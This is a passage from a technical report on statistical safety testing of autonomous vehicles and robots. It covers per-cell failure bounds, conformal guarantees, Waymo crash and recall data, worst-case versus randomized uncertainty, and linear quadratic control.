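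In one example, a car has driven through the winter in a city and will now drive there in summer. Weather and traffic data suggest that 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are adverse. The assessor states three beliefs: an 80% probability that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴ in winter, the same probability for summer, and a 90% probability that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. Many prior distributions are consistent with these beliefs. The method updates each of them on the failure-free scenarios from both seasons and reports the lowest resulting confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 10⁻³.

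With 200 summer scenarios and none from winter, the reported confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, and further winter evidence adds little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. However, most of the confidence comes from the stated beliefs, since 200 failure-free scenarios alone would support the claim with only 18% confidence.

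These figures don't seem to follow from the printed beliefs. Those beliefs allow, for example, the following prior, in which "unsafe" means a failure rate just above 10⁻³.

| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.1 |
| 0 | Unsafe | 0.1 |

After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure, this prior gives a confidence of 84.7% by Bayes' rule, so the lowest confidence cannot be 89.9%. With 20,000 winter scenarios, the confidence under this prior falls to 53%, because the extra winter evidence makes the last row, where the car never fails in winter but is unsafe in summer, more probable. Unless the calculation used conditions that the paper leaves out, the exchange of 1,000 scenarios for 120 is only an illustration, and more evidence from the old domain can lower the confidence.

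Better knowledge of the two seasons would make the winter evidence far more valuable. If records showed that summer and winter differ only in the share of adverse scenarios, with the same mix of conditions within the adverse and ordinary groups, the density ratio would be at most 0.91/0.86, or about 1.06, and 1,000 winter scenarios would be worth about 945 summer ones. To justify this assumption, the company would need to show that summer brings no conditions that winter driving had not covered, such as crowds of cyclists.

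## How an average can hide frequent failure in some conditions

Suppose P matches Q exactly and the simulator is perfect, so that a 1% limit on V_P also limits the failure rate in service to 1%. That rate is still an average over all conditions. A taxi could meet the limit if it failed on 1% of trips in every kind of weather, or if it failed on every trip in one kind of weather that occurs on 1% of trips and never failed in any other.

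### What the average allows in one cell

Like V_Q, V_P is the sum of the failure rates Vᵢ in the cells, each weighted by the cell's probability pᵢ, here under P:

V_P = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ.

None of these terms can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. If V_P is at most ε, then pᵢVᵢ ≤ ε, and therefore

Vᵢ ≤ ε/pᵢ.

A bound on V_P alone cannot give a tighter limit than this, because all the failures might lie in cell i. In the taxi example, rainy nights make up 4.8% of trips, so the taxi could fail on up to 21% of them and still meet a 1% guarantee. Under the same guarantee, a system could fail every time in a cell with less than 1% of the probability. One such cell in the earlier 32-cell example is fast urban driving at night in bad weather and heavy traffic, which has a probability of about 0.9%.

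The test results are more detailed than the guarantee because the engineer can count how many scenarios fell in each cell. The table assumes a zero-failure test with 1,375 scenarios and treats the expected number of scenarios in each cell as the actual number.

| Cell | Probability | Limit from ε/p | Tests in the cell | Limit from those tests, β = 10⁻⁶ | Same, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, fast highway, light traffic | 13.3% | 7.5% | 183 | 7.3% | 1.6% |
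| Rainy night | 4.8% | 21% | 66 | 19% | 4.4% |
| Fast urban night, bad weather, heavy traffic | 0.9% | none | 12 | 68% | 22% |

At β = 10⁻⁶, calculating a common cell's failure limit from its own tests gives a result barely tighter than ε/p. Accepting 95% confidence makes the limit considerably tighter, but an engineer who quotes 32 such limits should allow for one or two of them being wrong. Rarer cells may receive no tests at all. A cell with a probability of 0.1% has about a one-in-four chance of containing none of the 1,375 scenarios.

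### Testing each cell separately

The engineer can instead fix the number of scenarios in each cell and draw them from the distribution of conditions inside that cell. With m cells and an overall error probability of β, each cell's test may use β/m, so the number of failure-free scenarios per cell is

N ≥ ln(m/β) / ln(1/(1−ε)).

| Cells | Tests per cell for Vᵢ ≤ 1%, joint β = 10⁻⁶ | Total |
|---|---|---|
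| 1 | 1,375 | 1,375 |
| 4 | 1,513 | 6,052 |
| 32 | 1,720 | about 55,000 |
| 1,024 | 2,065 | about 2.1 million |
| 59,049 | 2,468 | about 146 million |

With 32 cells, splitting β adds only 345 tests per cell and lets the engineer certify the cells that pass even if others fail. An engineer who will claim nothing unless all 32 cells pass can use 1,375 tests in each, or 44,000 in total. A false claim would then require a cell with a failure rate above 1% to pass all 1,375 of its tests, which has a probability of at most 10⁻⁶.

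The total number of scenarios grows slightly faster than the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of factors. But when each cell is sampled directly, a rare cell needs no more scenarios than a common one. Sampling from P instead would take about 190,000 draws to collect 1,720 scenarios of fast urban driving on bad nights.

Separate limits also recombine easily. If each Vᵢ is at most εᵢ, then for any set of cell frequencies qᵢ,

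V_Q ≤ q₁ε₁ + q₂ε₂ + … + qₙεₙ.

If every cell has a failure limit of 1%, the overall rate is at most 1% however often each cell occurs, so a dispute over how often it rains at night doesn't affect the claim. With unequal limits, the frequencies matter. Suppose the limit is 5% for rainy nights and 0.5% for the other three taxi cells. The overall limit is 0.72% in the original city, where 4.8% of trips are on rainy nights, and 1.18% in a city where 15% are. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same idea for prediction intervals, and proves that its guarantee still holds when group frequencies change, as long as the distribution of data within each group stays the same. The taxi limits depend on the same condition, so the 5% limit may not hold in the second city if its rain is heavier than the rain the engineer tested in.

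Each cell's limit also applies to an average over the cell. A taxi that fails on at most 1% of rainy-night trips may still fail at every flooded underpass, if fewer than 1% of those trips include one.

### Situation coverage grids

Safety engineers call a table with one cell for each combination of operating conditions a situation coverage grid. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) builds one from factors such as lighting, obstacles and the presence of people, and deletes contradictory combinations. Covering the grid means testing every remaining cell, however rarely it occurs in use.

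*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) adds probabilities to a grid for a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. Four yes-or-no factors define 16 situations: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether a fixed obstacle, a person or another vehicle is nearby. For each situation, the grid lists the probability of moving to each of the others in the next step, and the probability of failing. With nothing nearby, for example, the vehicle has a 0.85 probability of staying in the same situation, 0.05 of meeting another vehicle and 0.01 of failing. With another vehicle nearby, the probability of failing in one step is 0.076.

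The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one. Proma and colleagues used a program called a model checker to calculate the probability of failure in fewer than ten steps from each starting situation. This probability ranged from 11% to 44%. The average is 27% if the starting situations are weighted equally, but in the four worst situations the probability is between 36% and 44%.

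The model includes only 12 of the 16 situations because Proma and colleagues assumed, for the case study, that the other four never occurred during testing. All four combine a doorway with an obstacle in the vehicle's path, even though the hazard analysis had identified doorways as critical. They acknowledge that testing can miss rare but dangerous situations in this way. The probabilities are best treated as an illustration of the method, since the safest starting situation in the model is the one with an obstacle, a person and another vehicle all nearby.

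A grid can also direct tests towards the cells most likely to reveal faults. Proma (2026), in *Targeting the Right Situations*, put five faults, one at a time, into the control software of a simulated drone that flies through a mine. Expert rules gave each situation a risk score, with narrow, dark tunnels scoring high. Each fault was tested in ten runs per method. Uniform random situations exposed the fault in 12 of 50 runs, and situations with a risk score above 0.7 exposed it in 48 of 50 (96%). Uniform sampling missed one of the five faults in all ten runs. The experiment is small, but it supports targeting when the purpose is to find faults. The 96% detection rate is not a failure rate for the drone. Targeting also has a blind spot, because a dangerous cell that the expert rules score as safe would receive no tests.

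### Why the cells can't become ever finer

An engineer might want to go beyond 32 cells and have a guarantee for each individual condition. Statisticians have studied the equivalent guarantee for conformal prediction and found that it is largely unattainable.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If the ranges are right for 95% of patients on average, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more often for older patients. A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with exactly the same age, symptoms and family history. Earlier proofs had shown that, when features are continuous, a method can guarantee this for every possible distribution only if its ranges have infinite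 expected length. A finite sample can't rule out unusual outcomes at one exact combination of features.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges wide enough that they are wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if all those patients belong to the same tenth, the ranges are wrong for only 5% of that group. This is the ε/p rule in reverse. The paper's main theorem is that, without assumptions about the data, no method can do much better than such crude constructions, so the ranges have to be very wide.

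If a controller either passes or fails in each condition, its worst group of probability δ contains all the conditions on which it fails, plus enough passing ones to bring the group's probability up to δ. Its failure rate in that group is V_P/δ. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% in every group with a probability of at least 4.8% therefore requires V_P ≤ 0.048%, which takes about 28,800 failure-free scenarios from P to establish. That number of tests is reasonable because the guarantee covers groups nobody thought to list, which testing cell by cell cannot do. But the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/δ, and covering arbitrarily small groups would require V_P = 0, which no finite number of random tests can establish.

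There are two ways around the theorem. One is to assume that behaviour changes gradually. If stopping distance can change only so fast with friction, tests at friction values of 0.30 and 0.32 bound the stopping distance at 0.31, but the engineer has to justify the assumed rate of change. The other is to restrict the groups, for instance to a fixed list or to sets of similar conditions. Barber and colleagues measure the flexibility of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way, which is d + 1 for balls in d dimensions. They prove that if the groups can divide almost any 2n + 2 points in every possible way, where n is the sample size, the ranges have to be just as wide, provided the guarantee must also hold for data that are exchangeable (equally likely in any order) but not independent. If the VC dimension is small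 compared with δn/(ln n)², the ranges can be nearly as narrow as the best of their type.

### Groups that overlap

A regulator may want separate guarantees for rain, darkness and school zones, but one trip can involve all three. Giving each combination of m such conditions its own cell creates up to 2ᵐ cells, many with little data.

Suppose a method uses one group's data to choose how cautious a system should be, and must keep the average failure rate in that group at or below 1%. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that with fewer than 99 records from the group, the method must choose its most cautious setting even if the records show no failures. For a taxi, that might mean not driving. For example, suppose there are records of 66 rainy nights, and exactly one of the 67 nights that include the next trip is bad. If each night is equally likely to be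 the bad one, there is a 1/67 chance, or about 1.5%, that it is the next trip and the 66 records all look perfect. This already exceeds the 1% target. The proof applies to rules that involve no randomness and use only that group's records, so a method that also uses data from similar groups could do better if the groups really are similar.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid splitting overlapping groups into cells. For a score such as stopping distance, their method calculates a limit that starts from a common value and adds an adjustment for each group the trip belongs to, such as one for rain and one for darkness. It chooses all the adjustments together, using every record. For each group G on a list of K groups, the share of new cases within the limit is at least the target, and at most

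target + K/((n + 1)P(G)),

where n is the number of records. With ten groups and 1,375 records, the excess is at most 2.4 percentage points for darkness, at 30% of trips. For rainy nights, the formula gives 15 points, so if the target is 90%, the result might be so cautious that it covers every case. A version with a random element meets the target exactly.

With five two-level factors, the list would have ten groups instead of 32 cells. It would include rain and darkness, but not rainy nights unless someone added them. The broader groups still limit failures on rainy nights. If the taxi fails on at most 1% of rainy trips, and 46% of rainy trips are at night, it can fail on at most 2.2% of rainy night trips. The limit on the overall average alone allowed 21%.

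These guarantees are weaker than a scenario guarantee in that they hold only on average over the records an engineer might have collected. An unlucky set of records can give a limit that is too low, and no β bounds the probability of this. The simplest method for overlapping groups is to calculate a limit for each group separately and apply the most cautious limit among the groups that include the trip. Aldirawi and Guo compare a general form of this method with adjusting the final limits directly. Both are valid, and neither is always less cautious.

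### Averages that concealed a failing condition

Robot benchmarks often report one success rate over many tasks. *ManipScope* (2026) tested 12 policies for robot arms on 48 tasks at three levels, with 100 trials per task. One policy, DM0.5, succeeded in 58% of trials at the easiest level and 7% at the hardest. Across six families of tasks, its success rate ranged from 13% to 60%. Its average is 34% if the families are weighted equally and 36% if the tasks are, both far above the 7% that applies to a user whose tasks are all at the hardest level. A different policy came first at each of the three levels, so the best choice depends on how often the robot will face each level.

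An average can also depend on how many trials each category has. *CASD* (2026) reports results on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters robot tasks in seven ways. The average is total successes divided by total trials, and the seven categories have different numbers of trials, so those with the most trials count most, whether or not they are the most common in use.

Driverless taxis are an example with much better averages. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, found a 68% reduction in crashes serious enough to report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

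Carrier Management (2026) reports that the institute found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for crashes with injuries show the largest reduction, 90%, in San Francisco. The two sets of figures also use different periods and human benchmarks, but the contrast suggests that performance in the same conditions can look weak by one requirement and strong by another.

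Neither set of crash figures showed a problem with school buses. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo attributed this to its software in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The software is designed not to hold up buses, and after an August update it sometimes classified the car as being in the school bus's way. Waymo, which knew of 12 citations and no collisions, recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

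*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles later that month because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

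Crash rates hid the problem partly because a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. A count of all traffic violations per mile would also have hidden it, because stopped school buses account for so little driving. To calculate how often the cars failed in this condition, we would need the number of stopped buses they met as well as the 25 violations. Human drivers do badly here too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January morning in Austin when a Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus.

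### Whether the average is the right target

The strongest reason to care about the average is that it determines total harm. A company with 10,000 trips a day should expect 10,000 × V_Q failures a day, however they are distributed across conditions. Suppose the taxi fails on 1% of dry day trips, which are 64.4% of all trips, and on 10% of rainy night trips. If engineers have time to halve only one of these rates, halving the first prevents about 32 failures a day and halving the second prevents 24, so a rule that always repairs the worst cell first would leave more people harmed.

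Comparison with human drivers can support the same view. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If a system is already safer on average than what it would replace, keeping it off the road until every cell is safe allows harm that it would have prevented.

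The opposing argument is that individuals do not face the average risk. The taxi in the example fails on one in five rainy night trips and on no other trips, which gives an overall failure rate of 0.96%. Rain falls on 16% of night trips, so someone who rides only at night, such as a night worker, faces a 3.2% chance of failure per trip, while someone who rides only by day faces none. The company can still truthfully advertise a failure rate below 1%. Barber and colleagues make the same point about patients, who are not helped by knowing that accurate predictions for others offset inaccurate ones for them. The risk can also fall on people who never chose to use the taxi, such as children at a school bus stop.

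Concentrated failures can also do more damage than the same number spread out. The taxi company expects an average of 96 failures a day. If rain always lasts all night, the company will have no failures on most nights and about 600 on a rainy one, when ambulances and tow trucks are already busy.

Both arguments are sound, and a regulator can act on both by setting a strict limit on the average and a looser one for each cell. Showing that the average is at most 0.1% takes 13,809 failure-free scenarios drawn from P. Showing that the failure rate is at most 2% in each of 32 cells takes another 27,392, with β = 10⁻⁶ for each of the two sets of claims. The total is about 41,000 scenarios, fewer than the 55,000 needed to show 1% in every cell. The regulator still has to choose the cells, and the limits give little protection to people in a bad condition that is spread across several cells.

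### Excluding the bad cell

A manufacturer can remove a bad cell from the ODD. If the taxi company stops service on rainy nights, the failures on those trips disappear from both the average and the list of cells. After Waymo's cars drove into standing water on fast roads, for example, the company tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a repair, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA letter.

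Even if exclusion works perfectly, the taxi company would turn away 480 of its 10,000 daily trips, all on wet nights. Walking is least attractive then, so some of those passengers will travel another way. If they all do, total harm falls only if the alternative fails on fewer than one in five of those trips. That depends on how human drivers perform on wet nights, which their average over all conditions does not measure.

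The company also has to recognise the excluded condition in time. If it misses one rainy night trip in ten, the overall failure rate drops from 0.96% to about 0.10%, but passengers on the missed trips still face a one-in-five chance of failure. Some conditions are hard to exclude. A school bus, for example, can stop on almost any street. Schools in Austin asked Waymo to stop driving when children are picked up and dropped off, and Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would. Stopping at those times would remove many trips that never pass a school bus.

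Waymo's cars were still on Austin's roads at 7:55 on the January morning the NTSB describes. The car in that incident stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on.

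## Which conditions to randomize and which to bound in the worst case

Testing cell by cell removes the need to know how often each cell occurs, but the engineer still needs a distribution for the conditions within each cell. For some conditions, nobody can justify one. A drone operator may have ten years of wind records but know only that the loaded drone weighs between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The engineer can then treat the wind as random and require the drone to cope with every mass in the range, which makes use of the wind records without inventing probabilities for the mass.

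To describe such a mixture, let δ now stand only for the conditions the engineer treats as random, with distribution P. Let θ stand for the conditions that the engineer knows only to lie in some set Θ. The controller x fails when f(x, δ, θ) > 0.

### Two guarantees with the same ε

A fixed-value guarantee limits the failure probability for each value of θ separately:

P{δ : f(x, δ, θ) > 0} ≤ ε, for every θ in Θ.

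A joint guarantee counts a draw of δ as a failure if any θ at all would make the controller fail:

P{δ : f(x, δ, θ) > 0 for some θ in Θ} ≤ ε.

The joint guarantee implies the fixed-value one, but the fixed-value guarantee doesn't imply the joint one. Suppose δ is uniform between 0 and 1, θ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the controller fails when the two differ by less than 0.005. For any given θ, the failing values of δ form an interval at most 0.01 long, so the fixed-value guarantee holds with ε = 1%. But for every δ, the controller fails at θ = δ, so the probability that some θ causes failure is 100%.

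The fixed-value guarantee is enough if θ is independent of δ. It also covers a θ that changes from trip to trip, because an average of rates below 1% is also below 1%. If θ can depend on δ, the engineer needs the joint guarantee. An opponent who sees δ before picking θ creates such a dependence. Weather can also create one. If the same cold nights bring both strong gusts and icy roads, wind and friction are linked, and a limit that holds for each friction value separately may not hold for the real combination.

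Both forms occur in practice. Gugat, in *Gas networks uncertainty and Probust constraints*, formulates both for pipelines and calls the joint form a "probust" constraint, from "probabilistic" and "robust". Network operators have historical data on how much gas customers withdraw, but hardly any observations of how much suppliers inject or how rough the pipes are inside. A fixed-value guarantee suits pipe roughness because it does not change with the day's demand. Suppliers may well adjust their injections to demand, so injections call for the joint form.

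NASA and the risk-management company DNV used the fixed-value form in a design competition, which Agrell, Crespo and colleagues (2025) describe in *The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty*. In one task, entrants had to keep the highest failure probability over all permitted values of the unknowns below 10⁻³, and then below 10⁻⁴. According to the instructions, the unknowns have only one true value.

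### What the guarantees cost to test

An engineer can test the joint guarantee by searching for the worst θ in each scenario. The engineer draws δ₁, …, δ_N, maximises f(x, δᵢ, θ) over Θ for each, and records a failure if the maximum is positive. As in an ordinary zero-failure test, 1,375 scenarios with no failures are enough for ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶. But each scenario now requires an optimisation instead of a single run, and a scenario that should fail can pass if the search misses the true maximum.

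The search is easy for some problems. Margellos, Goulart and Lygeros (2014), in *On the Road Between Robust Optimization and the Scenario Approach*, point out that if f is linear, convex or monotone in the bounded conditions, its maximum over a box lies at a corner. With n bounded conditions, the engineer then runs each scenario at 2ⁿ corners, which is 8 for three conditions and 1,024 for ten. If a heavier load always lengthens the stopping distance, each scenario needs only one run, at the heaviest load. In that case the two guarantees also coincide, because the same θ is worst for every δ.

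For the fixed-value guarantee, the engineer can instead test a grid of values of θ and divide β among them, as when testing separate cells. With 11 drone masses, 0.05 kg apart, each mass needs 1,614 failure-free scenarios, for a total of 17,754. These tests do not cover the masses in between unless the engineer can bound how fast the outcome changes with mass. If the drone's clearance from obstacles changes by at most 2 metres per kilogram, and every possible mass is within 0.025 kg of a tested one, the clearance at an untested mass differs by at most 5 cm from that at the nearest tested mass. The engineer can then cover the untested masses by counting a scenario as passed only if the drone has at least 5 cm to spare.

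| Method, with ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶ | Guarantee | One bounded condition | Three bounded conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only the value known to be worst | Joint | 1,375 runs | 1,375 runs |
| Run every corner of the box | Joint | 2,750 runs | 11,000 runs |
| Search for the worst value in each scenario | Joint | 1,375 searches | 1,375 harder searches |
| Grid of 11 values per condition, β divided | Fixed-value | 17,754 runs | about 2.8 million runs |

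The grid takes the most computation, even though its guarantee is weaker, because it doesn't use corners or a known worst value. The engineer can also reuse the same draws of δ at every grid value. If no draw fails at any of these values, 1,375 draws are enough for a joint guarantee covering the tested values.

The fixed-value guarantee is useful mainly for controllers that sometimes fail. The controller in the 0.005 example fails on about 1% of draws at almost every θ, so it has no realistic chance of passing a zero-failure test. No number of draws would support a useful joint limit for it, but 5,200 draws at each of 11 grid values, with no more than 52 failures at any of them, would support a fixed-value limit of 2%.

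Margellos and colleagues go further and turn the random conditions into bounded ones as well. They draw samples, find the smallest interval that contains the sampled values of each condition, and design for every combination inside the resulting box. They split ε and β among the conditions. With four random conditions, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, their formula requires 10,253 samples, regardless of the number of design variables. The corresponding formula for the scenario approach requires more samples once the design has over 51 variables. The box method also works for designs that are not convex, provided the engineer can solve the worst-case problem. Its drawback is that the box includes combinations that may never occur, such as the strongest wind with the worst of everything else.

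### Stable frequencies and fixed unknowns

Treating a condition as random makes sense if its values occur with frequencies that will persist during use. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) apply this test to a drone and consider a probability model realistic for the wind but not for the drone's mass.

Agrell and colleagues instead treat a parameter as random if its value varies, and as bounded if it has one true value that the analyst does not know. Engineers call these aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Their test can disagree with the previous one, as it does for the hospital with a single robot. Fleet records may show how often grippers are worn, but the hospital's own gripper is either worn or sound, so the hospital needs a fixed-value guarantee.

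Badings and colleagues tested what can happen when a designer ignores a fixed unknown, in this case the mass of a simulated drone. The drone had to reach a target position within 12 time steps without flying too fast. They designed one controller for a range of possible masses and another for a mass of exactly 1 kg, and calculated a minimum success probability for each from every starting state. When the true mass was at either end of the range, the controller designed for 1 kg fell short of its calculated minimum from 6% of starting states. The controller designed for the whole range never fell short, even when the true mass was somewhat outside the range. The experiment did not test the effect of giving the mass a badly chosen distribution.

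Their method also combines the two guarantees. For each of 20,000 samples of random noise, they calculate a box containing every next state that any permitted mass could produce, and count the sample as a success only if the whole box lies in the desired region. This calculation is joint for a single time step, and chaining the steps gives a fixed-value guarantee for the flight. The same reasoning would cover a drone whose mass changes during the flight, such as a crop sprayer.

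The method calculates an upper and a lower bound for each possible move between regions, and these bounds must all hold at once. With 480 regions and one action per region, for example, there could be 460,800 bounds. Dividing a 1% error probability among them widens the margin in each upper bound only from 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the error probability.

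### Conditions that someone else chooses

The frequency of a condition may change if somebody gains by changing it. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) point out that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which are unlikely to succeed. The attacker chooses the third, so the attacks that the experts rated most likely never happen.

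Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A defender who expects plan B and concentrates on it would save 540,000 lives on average. But if the attacker can find out before choosing whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, dividing the defences between the two would save 576,000. The probability that the attacker chooses plan A is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the attacker can discover. Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the lowest worst-case expected loss over all such probabilities.

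*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) likewise finds that the best way to divide a limited budget among sites depends on whether the threat is random or comes from an adversary.

Experiments with the board game Go have measured how much an adaptive opponent can change a failure rate. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The attacker did not play Go well, but it could cause KataGo to make serious blunders.

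KataGo's developers then added positions from this attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the new version never lost to the original attacker. A zero-failure test against that attacker would have given an excellent result. The attacker was then trained further against the new version, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and won 92% of games.

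Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender through nine rounds of attack and defence. A newly trained attacker still beat it in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, although this attack worked less well when the defender searched further ahead. So if someone tests a joint guarantee by searching for the worst θ and finds no further attack, one may still exist.

These attackers could query the program's neural network as often as they liked, which a driver can't do with a car. But a fleet of identical cars gives the public many chances to learn what one of them will do, and a human expert reproduced the attacks on KataGo.

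Less determined opponents can also shift the frequencies. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model pedestrians as players in a game against cars programmed to avoid accidents, and consider whether people could come to dominate the road. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online experiment in which people did bully an automated car in a simplified driving task. They were much less likely to do it again when the car's driving policy adapted to the bullying. The frequency of bullying therefore depended on the controller, so it can't be treated as part of a fixed P.

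*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports vandalism that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in danger. A company could measure the rate of such cases per million trips, but the rate might rise quickly if people learned that the car would not drive away.

### Measurement and the cost of a worst-case bound

An engineer who can measure a condition before or during operation may not need to choose between assigning it a distribution and guarding against a wide set of values. Weighing the drone to within 10 grams shrinks its range of possible masses from 500 grams to 20. The controller can then use the measured mass, and the guarantee needs to cover only the scale's error.

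Measuring an operating condition can make a worst-case bound much less restrictive. Suppose a car must always be able to stop within the 30 metres it can see ahead, ignoring reaction time. If road friction may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the car can't exceed 28 km/h, even on dry asphalt. If its sensors can establish that friction is at least 0.6, it can drive at 68 km/h. Without the measurement, guarding against icy roads more than halves the car's speed on most days.

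Such a loss of performance is a good reason to collect data, but it is not evidence about how often ice occurs. An engineer who switches to a distribution merely because the worst-case bound sacrifices too much performance has gained performance by assuming something about the weather. The switch is easier to defend when a bound covers a whole class of distributions, as in Lagoa and Barmish's polynomial example, where accepting a tiny risk allowed a much larger range of uncertainty.

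A narrow set also has a drawback, because values outside it can occur. If θ lies outside Θ on a share ρ of trips, the overall failure rate can be as high as ε + ρ. Suppose a drone company proves a joint limit of 0.1% for parcels of up to half a kilogram, but customers understate the weight and 2% of flights carry more. The company can then claim only a limit of 2.1%. Chen and colleagues see this danger in worst-case design.

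### Averages and worst cases in linear quadratic control

A fixed unknown that the engineer can estimate from experiments raises a further question. The data leave a range of plausible values, and the engineer could design for the worst of them or for their average. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare these options on a standard problem, the linear quadratic regulator. The system's state s changes according to

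s_{t+1} = A s_t + B u_t + w_t,

where u is the control input and w is normally distributed noise. The controller sets u = Ks, and the aim is to choose the matrix K that minimises the long-run average of a quadratic cost, which grows with the square of both the state and the input. The engineer does not know the matrices A and B and estimates them from N experiments with random inputs.

They compare three ways of using the estimate. Certainty equivalence treats it as exact. Robust control constructs an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true values with high probability, then minimises the largest loss over all systems in the ellipsoid, measuring each system's loss relative to its own best controller. Domain randomization minimises the average cost over a uniform distribution on the same ellipsoid. The ellipsoid shrinks as data accumulate.

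| Method | Excess cost for large N | Experiments needed before the bound applies grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(M)/N | v¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(M)/N | v¹¹b¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d‖M‖/N | the larger of v⁴ and 1/r² |

The entries leave out constants and factors that all three methods share. The matrix M combines how much an error in each direction raises the cost with how little an experiment reveals about that direction. Its trace, tr(M), adds up the contributions of all directions, whereas d‖M‖ multiplies the largest contribution by the number of unknowns, d. For large N, domain randomization achieves the rate tr(M)/N, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. For a system with three states and three inputs, d is 18, and the bound for robust control can be up to 18 times the bound for domain randomization if one direction dominates.

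Robust control has the advantage when data are scarce. In the last column, v measures the cost under optimal control, b is the larger of 1 and the size of B, and r measures how far the system can vary before no single controller of a certain type keeps every version stable. If v is 10, v¹⁰ is ten billion and v⁴ is ten thousand. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. 1/r² can be as large as v¹⁰, though it is often much smaller.

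A one-dimensional example shows how a small error in estimating A can leave a system unstable. The true value of A is 1.05, so the state grows by 5% per step without control. B is 1, and the cost function penalises control heavily. An engineer who estimates A as 1.01 and treats the estimate as exact gets K = −0.0424. The controlled state grows by a factor of 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076 per step, which doubles it about every 92 steps. Robust control over any range of A between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes the true value would stabilise the system.

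Domain randomization should also stabilise the true system here, if its range includes the true value. An unstable system has infinite cost, so the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise any part of the range that has positive probability. Averaging therefore acts much like a worst-case requirement for stability. This does not hold for robot training with a fixed penalty for crashing, because good results elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

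In simulations of a three-state system with 500 random seeds, domain randomization and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and caught up with certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that domain randomization needs less data than certainty equivalence, and their bound suggests the opposite. They conjecture, but have not proved, that robust control must be slower for large N.

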